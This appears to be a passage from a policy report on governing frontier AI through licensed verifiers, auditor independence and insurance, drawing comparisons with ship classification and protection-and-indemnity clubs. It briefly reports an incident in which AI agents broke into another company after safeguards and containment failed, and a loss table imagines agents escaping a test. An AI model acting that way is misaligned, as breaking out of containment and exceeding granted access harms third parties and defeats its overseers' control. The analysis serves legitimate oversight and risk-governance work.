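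The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a U.S. House of Representatives bill, tries to counter this by threatening the verifier's licence. A new Under Secretary of Commerce would have to revoke the licence if models the verifier had cleared turned out to lack adequate precautions. The verifier could keep it by showing that it had reported the problem and recommended an adequate remedy that the developer did not carry out. This gives verifiers a strong reason to look for faults, perhaps too strong. A verifier could protect itself by recommending every precaution it can think of, which resembles the defensive surveying that Lord Steyn feared in the Nicholas H case.

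The bill would also stop states from placing new duties on developers to undergo audits or verification for catastrophic risk. Its sponsors aim this provision at laws such as California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315. Voluntary state schemes would probably survive because they impose no duty on developers.

A Connecticut scheme may be of this kind. The law professor Gabriel Weil (2026) reports in *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* that a law passed there in the spring created a multi-year pilot that lets the state's consumer-protection department approve up to five verifiers. A certificate would help a developer in court without shielding it completely. Virginia has asked a state commission to study the idea.

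### Did California keep a liability shield?

Governor Gavin Newsom signed California's SB 813 on 9 September 2026, although Weil had written in July that it had failed. The bill had changed a great deal by then. CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) reproduces summaries of its successive versions. Under an early version, the attorney general would have designated private certifiers, and courts would have presumed that the developer of a certified model had taken reasonable care. An injured person would have had to disprove this to win.

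Later versions of SB 813 relied on a new state commission. The commission was to write two sets of rules, a minimum standard and an advanced one, according to an analysis by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. *SB 813* (2026), by the Office of Senate Floor Analyses, lists Fathom, a non-profit that promotes verifiers, as the bill's source.

The enacted text, which GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) reproduces, contains neither the presumption nor the commission, and it keeps no liability shield. In a lawsuit over harm, an audit done to a recognised standard is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case, so a jury can still find against a developer that presents a good audit.

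The law does not require developers to hire a verifier. A verifier may charge market rates to the company it assesses, as long as the payment does not depend on the result. The Office of Sen. Jerry McNerney's *Newsom Signs McNerney’s Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks* says the scheme takes effect on 1 January, but the state agency in charge has until the start of 2028 to write the criteria. Few developers will have much reason to buy a certificate unless insurers or large customers ask for one.

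Newsom signed a second law the same day, this one regulating auditors. According to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), from January 2029 only registered auditors may check whether a company's controls for its AI systems comply with state law. They may charge reasonable fees, but they may not have a financial interest in the company that would impair their independence or audit systems they helped to build. Nobody who held a relevant job at the company in the previous 12 months may work on the audit.

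An earlier version of the bill would also have stopped auditors from joining the company for 12 months after an audit. The enacted law bans job talks only while an individual is working on the audit, so an auditor can still hope for a job offer soon after it ends.

### The case for competing verifiers

*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) proposed a stronger bargain than California's. A government commission would license several private bodies, and a developer could opt in to one. That body would publish safety standards and audit the developer once a year. In return, nobody could sue the developer for harm that other people caused by misusing its models, unless the developer had been reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent.

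Ball wants the shield because he thinks lawsuits are a poor way to govern a technology with so many uses. If a fraudster cheats people by telephone, the victims can't sue the telephone company. He also thinks judges and juries with no expertise in AI would write the first real standards, shaped by the facts of whichever cases came to court.

He wants several bodies to compete, which should keep the rules from becoming steadily more complicated and expensive, and allow different methods of auditing. One body might specialise in models whose weights (the numbers that determine how a model behaves) anyone can download.

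Gillian Hadfield's "regulatory markets" would work much like Ball's proposal, except that, by Weil's account, developers would have to buy oversight from a licensed private regulator. Ball's certificate is optional, so he has to make it attractive. A developer that buys one mainly for the shield has the same reason as a shipowner to want the cheapest certificate that provides it.

Critics put this objection to Ball on Hyperdimensional, the newsletter where he writes. Someone who appears to be Ball replied that the government could revoke a verifier's licence, which would end the shield for every developer that verifier had certified. Developers would therefore have a reason to avoid a verifier known for accepting careless clients. But the reply also called revocation "really expensive" for a state, so the harm would have to be quite bad. If a verifier had certified half the industry, officials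 might well look for a reason not to revoke its licence.

Verifiers of AI developers face more pressure to keep their clients than ship classification societies do, because they have fewer of them. A large classification society loses little of its income when one tanker moves to a competitor. If a verifier has four clients that each pay $10 million a year, it loses a quarter of its income when one of them leaves.

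### The case for insurers

Weil compares competing verifiers to the credit-rating agencies before the 2008 financial crisis, which were under pressure to be lenient because issuers of securities could shop among them. He doubts that licensing would solve the problem, because a government able to second-guess the verifiers' technical judgments would have much less need for verifiers.

He would make developers carry liability insurance and let their insurers do the verifying. An insurer that underestimates the risk pays more in claims, and one that overestimates it loses the client. The insurer could employ its own specialists or hire an outside firm, which would then answer to the insurer, who loses money when the assessment is wrong. The government would set the minimum cover and check that insurers could pay claims.

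Weil's main historical example is Underwriters Laboratories (UL), which tests the safety of electrical goods and many other products. It began in 1894 with the backing of fire insurers, who needed to know which electrical equipment would cause fires. Manufacturers now pay for its tests. Weil thinks this still works because the people who buy a product are usually the ones it might hurt, so they look for UL's mark. But frontier AI can harm people who never bought anything from the developer.

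An insurer can't pay for a catastrophe that costs trillions of dollars, so it has no more reason than a paid auditor to estimate the risk of one correctly. Weil would require insurers to disclose their risk assessments and would hold them liable for false ones. He would also keep public oversight of the most extreme risks.

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) concentrates on keeping auditors independent, whoever hires them. Ball and Weil are both co-authors, although co-authorship does not imply agreement with every claim. The paper recommends that auditors disclose financial ties, that standard terms of engagement prevent developers from shopping for favourable auditors, and that people wait before moving from auditing to working for a developer, or the reverse. It also calls for a body to audit the auditors and for urgent work on payment models that make auditors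 less dependent on the companies they audit.

Independence alone would not make an audit reliable. Brundage and colleagues describe four levels of assurance. An auditor can rule out serious deception by the developer only at the highest level, and the top two levels are not yet feasible. An auditor chosen by an insurer would face the same limit as one chosen by the developer.

### Would insurers choose better?

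Ship classification began with insurers, much as UL did, and shipowners later came to pay for it. But a tanker can harm crews, cargo owners and people on the coast who have no say in which society surveys it. By Weil's reasoning, shipping is therefore a closer parallel to AI than UL is, and its history gives some reason to expect that AI developers would also end up paying their certifiers.

Even without a change in insurance law, insurers could come to rely on certificates that developers commission. An insurer that has to assess a developer might find it cheaper to ask the developer to buy a certificate from an auditor on an approved list. Other insurers could then accept the same certificate. Weil's plan would then work like the shipping arrangement, with the insurer relying on a certificate commissioned by the party it insures. To prevent this, a law would have to require the insurer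 to hire the auditor itself.

The Prestige is harder for Weil to explain. The London P&I Club insured the ship's owner for up to $1 billion of oil pollution, yet the ship broke up while it had both that cover and a class certificate. If having money at stake makes insurers check carefully, the club should have had a strong reason to do so.

But the club had much less at stake than the policy suggests. It will probably pay only the small deposit it made after the spill, and even without a dispute it would have passed most of a large claim to other clubs and reinsurers. Hull underwriters split their risks too. If these insurers checked too little, one reason may be that each stood to lose only a little, so we cannot infer from their conduct what an insurer would do if it kept most of the loss.

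The early hull clubs are some evidence that an insurer that bears the losses would inspect more carefully, since their members bore one another's losses directly and many clubs inspected every ship. But the "rust-bucket clubs" also bore their losses and kept accepting bad ships. Both cases are consistent with Weil's view that bearing risk is necessary but not sufficient for good verification. Weil says an insurer also needs adequate capital.

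Shipping is stronger evidence against Weil's confidence in competition. Suppose a careful insurer thinks a developer has a one in 50 chance each year of causing a $1 billion loss, and so charges at least $20 million a year. A rival puts the chance at one in 200 and charges $5 million. Even if the careful insurer is right, there is an 82% chance of no such loss in ten years, during which the rival would look well run while the careful insurer had no client. Weak insurance markets had a similar effect in shipping, where the OECD found insurers covering plainly substandard ships.

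Weil also argues that the precautions that prevent ordinary claims make catastrophes less likely. He cites the July 2026 breach in which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, after safeguards and containment had failed. The same failures could lead to something far worse. The overlap is much weaker in shipping, because an owner can prevent injuries on deck and damage to cargo but still let the frames in a ballast tank rust. It may be stronger in AI, but a developer could still reduce its claims for ordinary errors, such as false statements by a chatbot, without improving containment.

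Shipping does not refute Weil's plan, but it suggests that the plan needs insurers to keep a large share of each loss and to examine developers themselves, even when someone else has certified them. The usual proposal, which makes insurance depend on a private certificate, gives insurers an excuse to skip that examination.

Another option is to take the choice away from both the developer and the insurer. The best evidence of safer ships comes from port inspections, and shipowners don't choose the inspectors and mostly don't pay them. A licensing body could likewise assign auditors to developers and pay them from a levy on the industry. Developers could no longer replace an incompetent auditor, so they would need a way to appeal.

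### A developer with open findings changes auditor

If developers keep choosing their own auditors, the law could at least make it harder for them to escape an auditor's findings by switching auditors. IACS's transfer procedure does this for ships with overdue repairs, and most of it would carry over to AI.

Suppose a California developer receives an audit report in February 2029 with two findings. The environments where the developer tests its models can reach the internet, and the auditor wants this fixed by 31 March. Employees can copy model weights without a second person's approval, which the developer must change by 30 June. The auditor plans to examine in September how the developer monitors its own AI agents. In May, with neither problem fixed, the developer hires a different auditor.

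California's laws do little about this. Under AB 1405, the old auditor gives its report to the developer and must keep the report and supporting documents for ten years, but it doesn't have to send them to the new auditor. The new auditor must describe any material gaps in its evidence, so a careful one would ask for the old report and mention a refusal, but a lenient one could decide that the gap wasn't material. SB 813 has no rule on changing verifiers.

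The sponsors' summary of the FRONTIER Act mentions no such rule. But verifiers would submit assessment reports through a secure official channel, so the government would presumably have a copy of the old findings even if the developer wanted to disregard them.

Under a rule modelled on the shipping procedure, a developer changing auditors would have to authorise the old auditor to release its file before the new auditor could start. The old auditor would send the new auditor a list of open findings within two working days and the full file within a month.

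| In the old auditor's file | What travels | What the new auditor may do |
|---|---|---|
| Test environments open to the internet, overdue since 31 March | The finding and its deadline | Issue no certificate until the old auditor confirms the fix |
| Copying of weights, due 30 June | The finding, with the same deadline | Issue an interim certificate that lists it, then judge the fix itself |
| Monitoring of agents, planned for September | Earlier test results, but no finding | Decide for itself how closely to look |
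| Test results and the pass marks applied to them | All of them, within a month | Reuse recent results after repeating some of the tests |

Exempting smaller developers, as IACS exempts younger ships, would be hard to justify because nobody has an accident record to base the threshold on. Liberia's version of the rule, which has no such exemption, is the safer model.

Findings should attach to the AI company rather than to a single model, because a ship keeps the same hull for decades, while a developer can replace a model in months and claim that the finding applied only to the old one. Ball, like Brundage and colleagues, prefers to oversee whole companies instead of single models, for related reasons. Brundage and colleagues also want an audit's conclusions to lapse when the assumptions behind them no longer hold. That makes sense for a clean result, but an open finding should stay open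 until somebody has checked the fix.

The month allowed for the full file is also long by AI standards. A developer could release a new model on its interim certificate before the new auditor had read about the old auditor's concerns. One remedy is to limit the interim certificate to models already in use.

Auditors may resist handing over their files when a developer moves to a competitor, because some test questions lose their value if they leak. Some classification societies were just as reluctant to hand over thickness measurements until IACS required it. The old auditor could also refuse to accept a good fix to punish the client for leaving. This would be a serious power in a market with only a few auditors, so the developer should be able to ask the licensing body for a ruling.

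The developer could avoid much of this by leaving its auditor in January, before the first report, when there would be no findings to pass on. A shipowner can similarly move a ship to another classification society before surveyors condemn its steel at a special survey. A thorough entry assessment by the new auditor would help, but the developer would still have chosen that auditor. Publishing the date of every change of auditor would cost little and at least show insurers and customers which developers tend to leave shortly before an assessment.

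The transfer rule would also need to bind every auditor whose certificate counts. If it covered only California's registered auditors, a developer could still skip the California audit and show its customers a certificate from elsewhere.

### What could stop an uncertified developer?

An AI certificate, like a ship's classification, would matter little unless others required it. No institution could stop a developer as simply as a port detains a ship, but several could help enforce the requirement.

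Governments can refuse to buy from uncertified developers. Brundage and colleagues recommend writing audits into public procurement, with the strictest requirements in fields such as health and defence, and the FRONTIER Act would leave states free to set their own purchasing rules. Developers that want government contracts would have to comply, but a developer could ignore the requirement if it sells mainly to consumers and private companies, or uses its most dangerous model only internally. Refusing to buy is therefore more like an oil company declining to charter a ship than a port detaining one.

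Cloud providers could reach further, because training and running a frontier model takes enormous computing power. A provider could stop an uncertified developer's work within hours by refusing to serve it. But the provider would lose a very large customer, and some of the biggest providers develop frontier models or have invested in companies that do. Developers with their own data centres would have to deny themselves computing power. A provider also can't recall weights that a developer has already published. Anyone who has them can run the model elsewhere and, as Ball notes, remove its safeguards, often with little computing power.

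Regulators can fine a developer for having no verifier. The FRONTIER Act sets a maximum of $1 million per violation per day, or $365 million a year for a single continuing violation. A developer that only just qualified as very large would have average revenue of about $1.7 billion a year, so the fine could take more than a fifth of it. A developer with revenue of $50 billion a year would lose only 0.7% of it, and paying the fine might be cheaper than making the changes a strict verifier would demand.

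The bill's emergency orders are the closest equivalent to detaining a ship. If a verifier concluded that a model posed an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have to tell the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours. The Secretary could then suspend the model's development, release or use inside the company. A provisional order would expire after 45 days and a final one after 90, although the Secretary could renew a final order on a fresh finding. Violations could cost up to $10 million a day, and wilful ones would be crimes.

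An emergency order would apply even to a model that never leaves the developer's premises, whereas a port cannot detain a tanker that stays at sea. But port inspectors often detain ships for defects that pose no imminent threat of disaster. The Secretary could not use an emergency order merely because a developer had no certificate or had left an auditor's finding unresolved for a year.

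## Could AI developers be insured as shipowners are?

Shipowners keep their ships in class partly because they would otherwise lose valuable insurance, such as a tanker's $1 billion of cover for oil pollution. An AI certificate would give developers the same incentive only if they had insurance they needed to keep. In late 2026, they have very little cover compared with the harm they might cause.

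### What insurers will cover

Aon, a large insurance broker, estimates that more than 90% of the AI losses insurers cover today fall under ordinary business policies that neither mention AI nor exclude it, according to Hindustan Times' *AI runs into its next big obstacle*. Insurers have mostly not charged for this "silent" cover, and many are preparing to exclude the risk.

Verisk, whose standard policy forms many American insurers use, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in January 2026. According to *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026), a paper from the think tank CSIS, more than 60 insurers filed for AI exclusions during the year, and state regulators had reportedly approved over 80% of such requests by April. The insurer W.R. Berkley proposed excluding any claim involving "any actual or alleged use" of AI. Under that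 wording, it could refuse a claim merely because the plaintiff alleges that AI was involved.

An insurer that files an exclusion may never use it. AIG has said it has no current plans to apply its own. Marsh, the largest broker, has told insurers that if they impose AI exclusions, it will advise clients to seek cover from other insurers. Silent cover may therefore shrink more slowly than one would expect from the filings.

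A few insurers sell policies written for AI. Munich Re covers errors by AI models up to $50 million. Armilla, which sells through the Lloyd's market, deals only in AI liability, according to *Armilla AI* by Lloyd's. OpenAI had reportedly obtained up to $300 million of cover for emerging AI risks by October 2025. The head of Testudo, another specialist insurer, told the Wall Street Journal that the largest developers would buy billions of dollars of cover but that nobody sells that much.

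Anthropic gave investors a similar warning when it filed to sell shares to the public in October 2026. Its prospectus says that after a catastrophe "potentially the insurance industry in the aggregate" might lack the capacity to cover the loss, as National Law Review's *Anthropic’s IPO Filing Raises Big Insurance Question* reports. Companies routinely list every risk they can think of in a prospectus, so the warning is not a forecast. Risks fill 93 of the 335 pages in Anthropic's, according to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*. But Anthropic's insurance has already failed to cover one loss in full, a $1.5 billion copyright settlement, according to Sellers (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big*.

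Developers pass some of their risk to customers. OpenAI's standard business terms cap its liability to a customer at what the customer paid in the previous twelve months, although OpenAI offers separate protection against intellectual property claims. A company that builds a product on OpenAI's models may therefore have to bear most of a large loss itself. Such companies are the main buyers of the new AI insurance policies.

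### What does an AIUC-1 certificate cover?

The closest existing parallel to class is AIUC-1, a standard for AI agents, systems that carry out tasks with little human supervision. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), a start-up co-founded by a former Anthropic employee, launched it in 2025. In February 2026 ElevenLabs, which makes voice agents for customer support and sales, became the first company with insurance tied to AIUC-1 certification, according to AIUC's *ElevenLabs secures first-of-its-kind AI Agent insurance* (2026). The policy covers mistakes such as giving a customer wrong information.

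A certificate applies to particular agents in use, not to everything a company does. Sigman (2026), in *What is AIUC-1?*, describes four steps, which usually take four to eight weeks:

1. AIUC compares the company's policies and safeguards with the standard.
2. AIUC helps the company to fix the gaps.
3. AIUC tests the agent for false answers, leaks of data, unsafe use of tools and similar faults.
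4. An auditor examines the evidence and decides whether the agent meets the standard.

Sigman works for Schellman, the first firm that AIUC authorised to do these audits. Schellman (2026) says it collects the audit evidence, while AIUC runs the tests and issues the certificate. AIUC repeats its tests every quarter and the certified company has a new audit every year, so an agent gets more frequent checks than a ship.

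The second and third steps conflict, because AIUC tests safeguards that it helped to put in place. California's AB 1405 will forbid registered auditors to do this. Zeltser, in *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification*, sees a wider conflict of interest. AIUC writes the standard, authorises the auditors, tests the agents, issues the certificates and sells the insurance. The company being certified chooses its auditor and which agent to submit.

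AIUC's founders reply that AIUC itself would bear losses on certified agents. This gives it a better incentive than a classification society has if it bears a substantial part of each loss, but it is unclear how much it bears. In its announcement about ElevenLabs, AIUC says that "leading insurers" offer the policy.

ElevenLabs's agents went through more than 5,000 simulated attacks and failures. If an agent passes all 5,000 tests, and the tests are a fair sample of its work, its true error rate could still be as high as 0.06%, at 95% confidence. At that rate, it would make about 600 errors in a million conversations a year. If each error cost $100, the total would be $60,000, which an insurer can easily cover. But an error that occurs once in ten million conversations and costs $1 billion would add $100 million to the expected annual loss, and 5,000 tests would almost certainly miss it.

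AIUC-1 includes controls against catastrophic misuse. CompliancePoint's *What is AIUC-1* quotes them as requiring a company to "implement or document" guardrails, and Zeltser warns that documents alone can satisfy some requirements in this part of the standard. A certificate for a sales agent also does not cover how the developer of the underlying model trains it, secures its weights or contains its more dangerous versions.

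AIUC made a related argument in its *Response to Consultation* to the Financial Stability Board, an international body that monitors the financial system. AIUC argued that assessing a model alone cannot establish whether a company adequately controls an agent built on it. Both arguments can be right, because an insurer of frontier developers would need to examine the developer, while an insurer of businesses that use those developers' models would need to examine each deployment.

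### Proposals for mutual cover

Cristian Trout wants the law to make frontier developers insure against catastrophes. He works for AIUC, which could gain from such a mandate. Two research organisations, not AIUC, funded his paper, *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025). In it, he asks when insurance reduces harm despite "moral hazard", the tendency of people to take less care when someone else will pay. An insurer can counter this by inspecting its customers, charging careless ones more or refusing to cover them. Insurance makes an activity safer only if these measures outweigh the moral hazard.

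Trout expects the largest benefit where developers would otherwise have weak reasons to be careful. A developer that could never pay for a catastrophe loses little more if the damage is greater. Overconfident founders and competition for market share can add to the problem. Developers have stronger reasons to prevent ordinary product faults, because dissatisfied customers can switch to another developer.

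He therefore rejects a broad mandate that developers could meet with any policy. His mandate would cover only the catastrophic risks that insurers normally exclude. Developers could not meet it with a "pure captive", a subsidiary that insures only its owner. Ideally, a single specialised mutual insurer, owned by the developers, would cover them all.

If there were only one insurer, a developer could not leave for a cheaper one that inspects less. The protection and indemnity clubs need detailed rules on quotations to get part of this effect. A monopoly could overcharge, but if it were a mutual, its members could return the surplus to themselves. The bigger danger is that members would agree to be lenient with one another, since they would pay for losses only up to the limit of the cover and people outside the mutual would bear the rest.

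*Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, July 2026) also mentions the mutual. Its co-authors include people at insurers, Anthropic and OpenAI, and not all of them endorse every claim. Most of the paper concerns businesses that make or use AI agents. It sets out eight things insurers need to build, including a shared database of incidents, models of catastrophes, technical standards and clearer contracts. It argues that with these in place, insurers could offer coverage limits in the billions by 2030.

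The paper proposes separate institutions for the worst risks, such as biological weapons or the loss of control over an AI system. These institutions could include a mutual for frontier developers, government backstops and catastrophe bonds, whose investors lose money if a specified disaster occurs. It also advises ordinary insurers to exclude, for now, losses that begin with a failure at the company supplying the model.

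Some people in the industry called the paper's warnings overblown and part of a campaign to sell AI insurance, according to PYMNTS's *Insurance Industry May Be Unprepared for Agentic AI Risks* (2026). AIUC does sell the kind of cover that the paper recommends. This commercial interest is a good reason to doubt the forecast for 2030, but a weaker reason to doubt the warning about catastrophes, which Anthropic has repeated to its own investors.

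*When Algorithms Sail Without Owners* (Afroze, 2026), a paper for a symposium of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, follows the shipping clubs most closely. It proposes one pool each for finance, health care and human resources. Each pool would be for the companies that sell AI systems in that sector and the organisations that use them, rather than for frontier developers. Membership would be compulsory above a certain size. For example, an employer that used AI for more than 10,000 employment decisions a year would have to join.

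Victims would claim from the pool without proving who was at fault, and the pool could then recover the money from a negligent member. Afroze suggests that the pool pay the first $50 million of each claim. All the pools would share the next $450 million, and reinsurers would cover anything above $500 million.

If the three pools divided the shared layer equally, the pool responsible for a $500 million claim would pay $200 million, or 40% of it. A shipping club in the earlier example bore about 6% of a claim that size, so each of Afroze's pools would have much more reason to supervise its members. But the pools might often suffer losses together, because hospitals, banks and employers may all depend on the same company's models. Three companies supply the models behind more than 80% of deployments, according to the figure Trout and colleagues use.

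### The warning from cyber insurance

Daniel Schwarcz and Josephine Wolff raise the main objection to these plans in *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance* (2025). Based on the record of cyber insurance, they doubt that insurers will price AI risks accurately or do much to reduce them. Insurers have done neither well for hacking, which has a longer record of claims, and they may do worse with AI.

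CSIS gives some support to both sides. It credits cyber insurers with setting much of what companies do about security, at a time when federal law covered only a few sectors. But it finds that the market took about 20 years to mature and never developed a good way to verify what customers said about themselves. For example, a company could simply tick a box to say it made secure backups. Trout acknowledges that critics have documented cases, across several kinds of insurance, in which insurers underpriced policies to win business or encouraged this sort of box-ticking.

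There are three main replies. Trout proposes changing the structure of the market. Cyber insurers compete for many thousands of customers and may not find it worthwhile to examine each one closely. A mutual with five members, each facing losses in the billions, could afford to keep specialists at every developer all year. It would also have no rivals to compete with on price.

Trout and colleagues would also rely less on past claims. They propose that insurers test AI systems before covering them, much as companies hire friendly hackers to look for weaknesses, and use the scores to set premiums. CSIS proposes licensed verifiers and a national incident database to address the shortage of information.

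These replies are fairly convincing for common errors, since an insurer can run thousands of tests and compare the scores with later claims. They are much less convincing for catastrophes. Even a specialist with full access to a developer can't easily tell a yearly risk of one in 100 from one in 1,000, though the fair premium for the first is ten times higher. An insurer that can't estimate the risk precisely might still make developers safer by requiring sensible precautions. A mutual could therefore be worthwhile even if Schwarcz and Wolff's objection about pricing is correct, but the case for it would have to rest on its inspections rather than its premiums.

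### How unlike ships are AI developers?

| | Ships in the clubs | Frontier AI developers |
|---|---|---|
| Number of members | Thousands of shipowners | Perhaps five to ten |
| Independence of losses | Mostly separate accidents | One flaw or attack could affect several developers |
| Claims history | More than 150 years | A few years |
| Stability of the thing surveyed | A hull lasts for decades | A developer can replace a model in months |
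| Largest loss against capital | Joint reinsurance reaches $3.35 billion; the Prestige award was about €1.4 billion | A catastrophe could cost $100 billion or far more, with a handful of members to pay |
| Rivalry among members | Owners compete, but each has many competitors | Every member competes directly with the others |

The lack of a useful claims history may be hard to fix. AI claims have ranged from the 812 Canadian dollars that Air Canada lost over its chatbot's false promise to Anthropic's $1.5 billion settlement, so an average would mean little. Collecting claims for longer won't be enough, because the length of task that agents can complete is doubling roughly every four months, according to Trout and colleagues. At that rate, claims from two years ago would involve agents that could handle tasks only one sixty-fourth as long as today's agents can.

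A survey of an AI system also goes out of date faster than a survey of a ship. A surveyor who measures a steel plate can reasonably estimate how thick it will be in two years. AIUC suggests that a company reassess an agent after a material change to its model, instructions, tools, permissions or memory, among other things. An insurer could limit reassessment to the parts that changed, as AIUC prefers, but it would still need to hear about each change promptly, so a yearly certificate would not be enough.

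Rivalry between developers could both help and hinder a mutual insurer. Frontier developers understand one another's technology, much as members of the early hull clubs understood their neighbours' ships. Each might also suffer if another's accident turned the public or regulators against the whole industry. But no developer would want a competitor's engineers examining its unreleased models, and a rival could use its vote in the mutual to demand precautions that slowed others down. The mutual would need independent inspectors who could keep secrets, and a way for members to appeal against unfair demands.

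Competition law would be another obstacle. Afroze thinks AI pools would need an exemption written into law. The European Commission exempted the clubs only after they changed their rules, and a proposal to let a few of the world's most valuable companies set safety terms together would probably attract more suspicion.

### A pool of five against a pool of thousands

For a mutual, the most important difference between shipowners and AI developers is whether members have losses at the same time. Suppose one pool insures 5,000 ships, each with a one in 1,000 chance of a $100 million loss in any year. Another insures five developers, each with a one in 50 chance of a $5 billion loss. These figures are invented so that each pool pays an average of $500 million a year.

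Each pool's target is enough money to pay all its claims in 199 years out of 200. The last column assumes that half of each developer's risk comes from a shared cause, such as a flaw in software that they all use. This cause has a one in 100 chance of striking each year, and when it does, all five developers lose $5 billion.

| | 5,000 ships | Five developers, separate losses | Five developers, half the risk shared |
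|---|---|---|---|
| Average claims a year | $500 million | $500 million | $500 million |
| Money needed | $1.2 billion | $5 billion | $25 billion |
| Money needed per member | $240,000 per ship | $1 billion | $5 billion |

The ship pool can expect about five losses a year and will rarely have more than twelve, so it needs funds of only 2.4 times its average yearly claims. A pool of five AI developers would usually have no losses in a year, but a single loss would cost ten times its average yearly claims. Pooling still helps the developers if their losses are independent, because each needs $1 billion in the pool rather than the $5 billion it would need to meet the same standard alone.

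This saving disappears if a shared flaw causes losses at all five developers in the same year. The pool then needs $25 billion, and each developer must provide $5 billion, as much as if it had insured itself. Adding five more developers with the same flaw would double the total without reducing each member's share.

Shipping has shared risks too, and its insurers can withdraw cover for them rather than pool them. During the war with Iran in March 2026, they withdrew war-risk cover for ships in the Strait of Hormuz, according to CSIS. An AI insurer that did the same during a wave of attacks would leave developers without cover when they most needed it.

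One advantage of a small pool is that its members have a strong reason to find out what the others are doing before a loss happens. If five developers share losses equally and one of them has a $5 billion loss, each of the other four pays $1 billion. A shipowner who pays a few thousand dollars towards a claim against a stranger's tanker has almost no reason to check how that tanker is run.

Relying on calls to members after an accident would be a risky way to fund such a pool. A $100 billion loss would require $20 billion from each of the five. Anthropic could in principle pay its share. According to the reading of its prospectus in thezvi's *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, it has about $131 billion on hand, but it has also committed to buying roughly $800 billion of computing power. An accident of that size could also frighten away customers and investors across the industry just as the mutual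 asked its members for money. The members would therefore need to pay much of the money in advance or set it aside where their other creditors could not reach it.

### Which losses could a certificate help to insure?

Insurance tied to a certificate works best for losses that are frequent enough to test for, small enough for one insurer to cover and mostly confined to one customer. Larger losses need other arrangements.

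| Loss | Who could plausibly cover it |
|---|---|
| A customer-service agent promises refunds that the company does not owe | An insurer that relies on a certificate |
| An agent leaks one client's records | The same insurer, up to a limit of perhaps $50 million |
| A faulty model causes errors at thousands of businesses | A developers' mutual and its reinsurers |
| A developer's own agents escape a test and damage other companies | A developers' mutual, if the loss is a few billion dollars |
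| An AI-assisted attack on infrastructure costs $100 billion | A mutual for the first few billion, then a government |
| An engineered pandemic kills millions, or people permanently lose control of AI | Nobody, in any meaningful sense |

Some losses don't fit this table because they result from deliberate choices rather than accidents. For example, if an insurer paid the claims against a developer that copied books without permission, it would encourage others to do the same. A certificate could at most confirm how the developer obtained its data.

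Governments have precedents for backing losses like those in the fifth row. The United States has backed nuclear operators since 1957 under the Price-Anderson Act, and insurers of terrorism losses since 2002. Britain helped create a terrorism pool in 1993, after bombings in London drove reinsurers out of the market. CSIS wants Congress to prepare something similar for AI, although it notes that the nuclear scheme covers only about a hundred reactors under a single regulator.

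With a backstop, more victims would receive compensation, but developers could become less careful. Trout uses the term "charity hazard" for when a company takes more risk because it expects a government to rescue it. A government could charge developers a fee for the backstop that varies with their precautions. It would have the same difficulty as an insurer in setting that fee, so it would need its own inspectors, particularly for accidents that would cost more than the mutual's limit.
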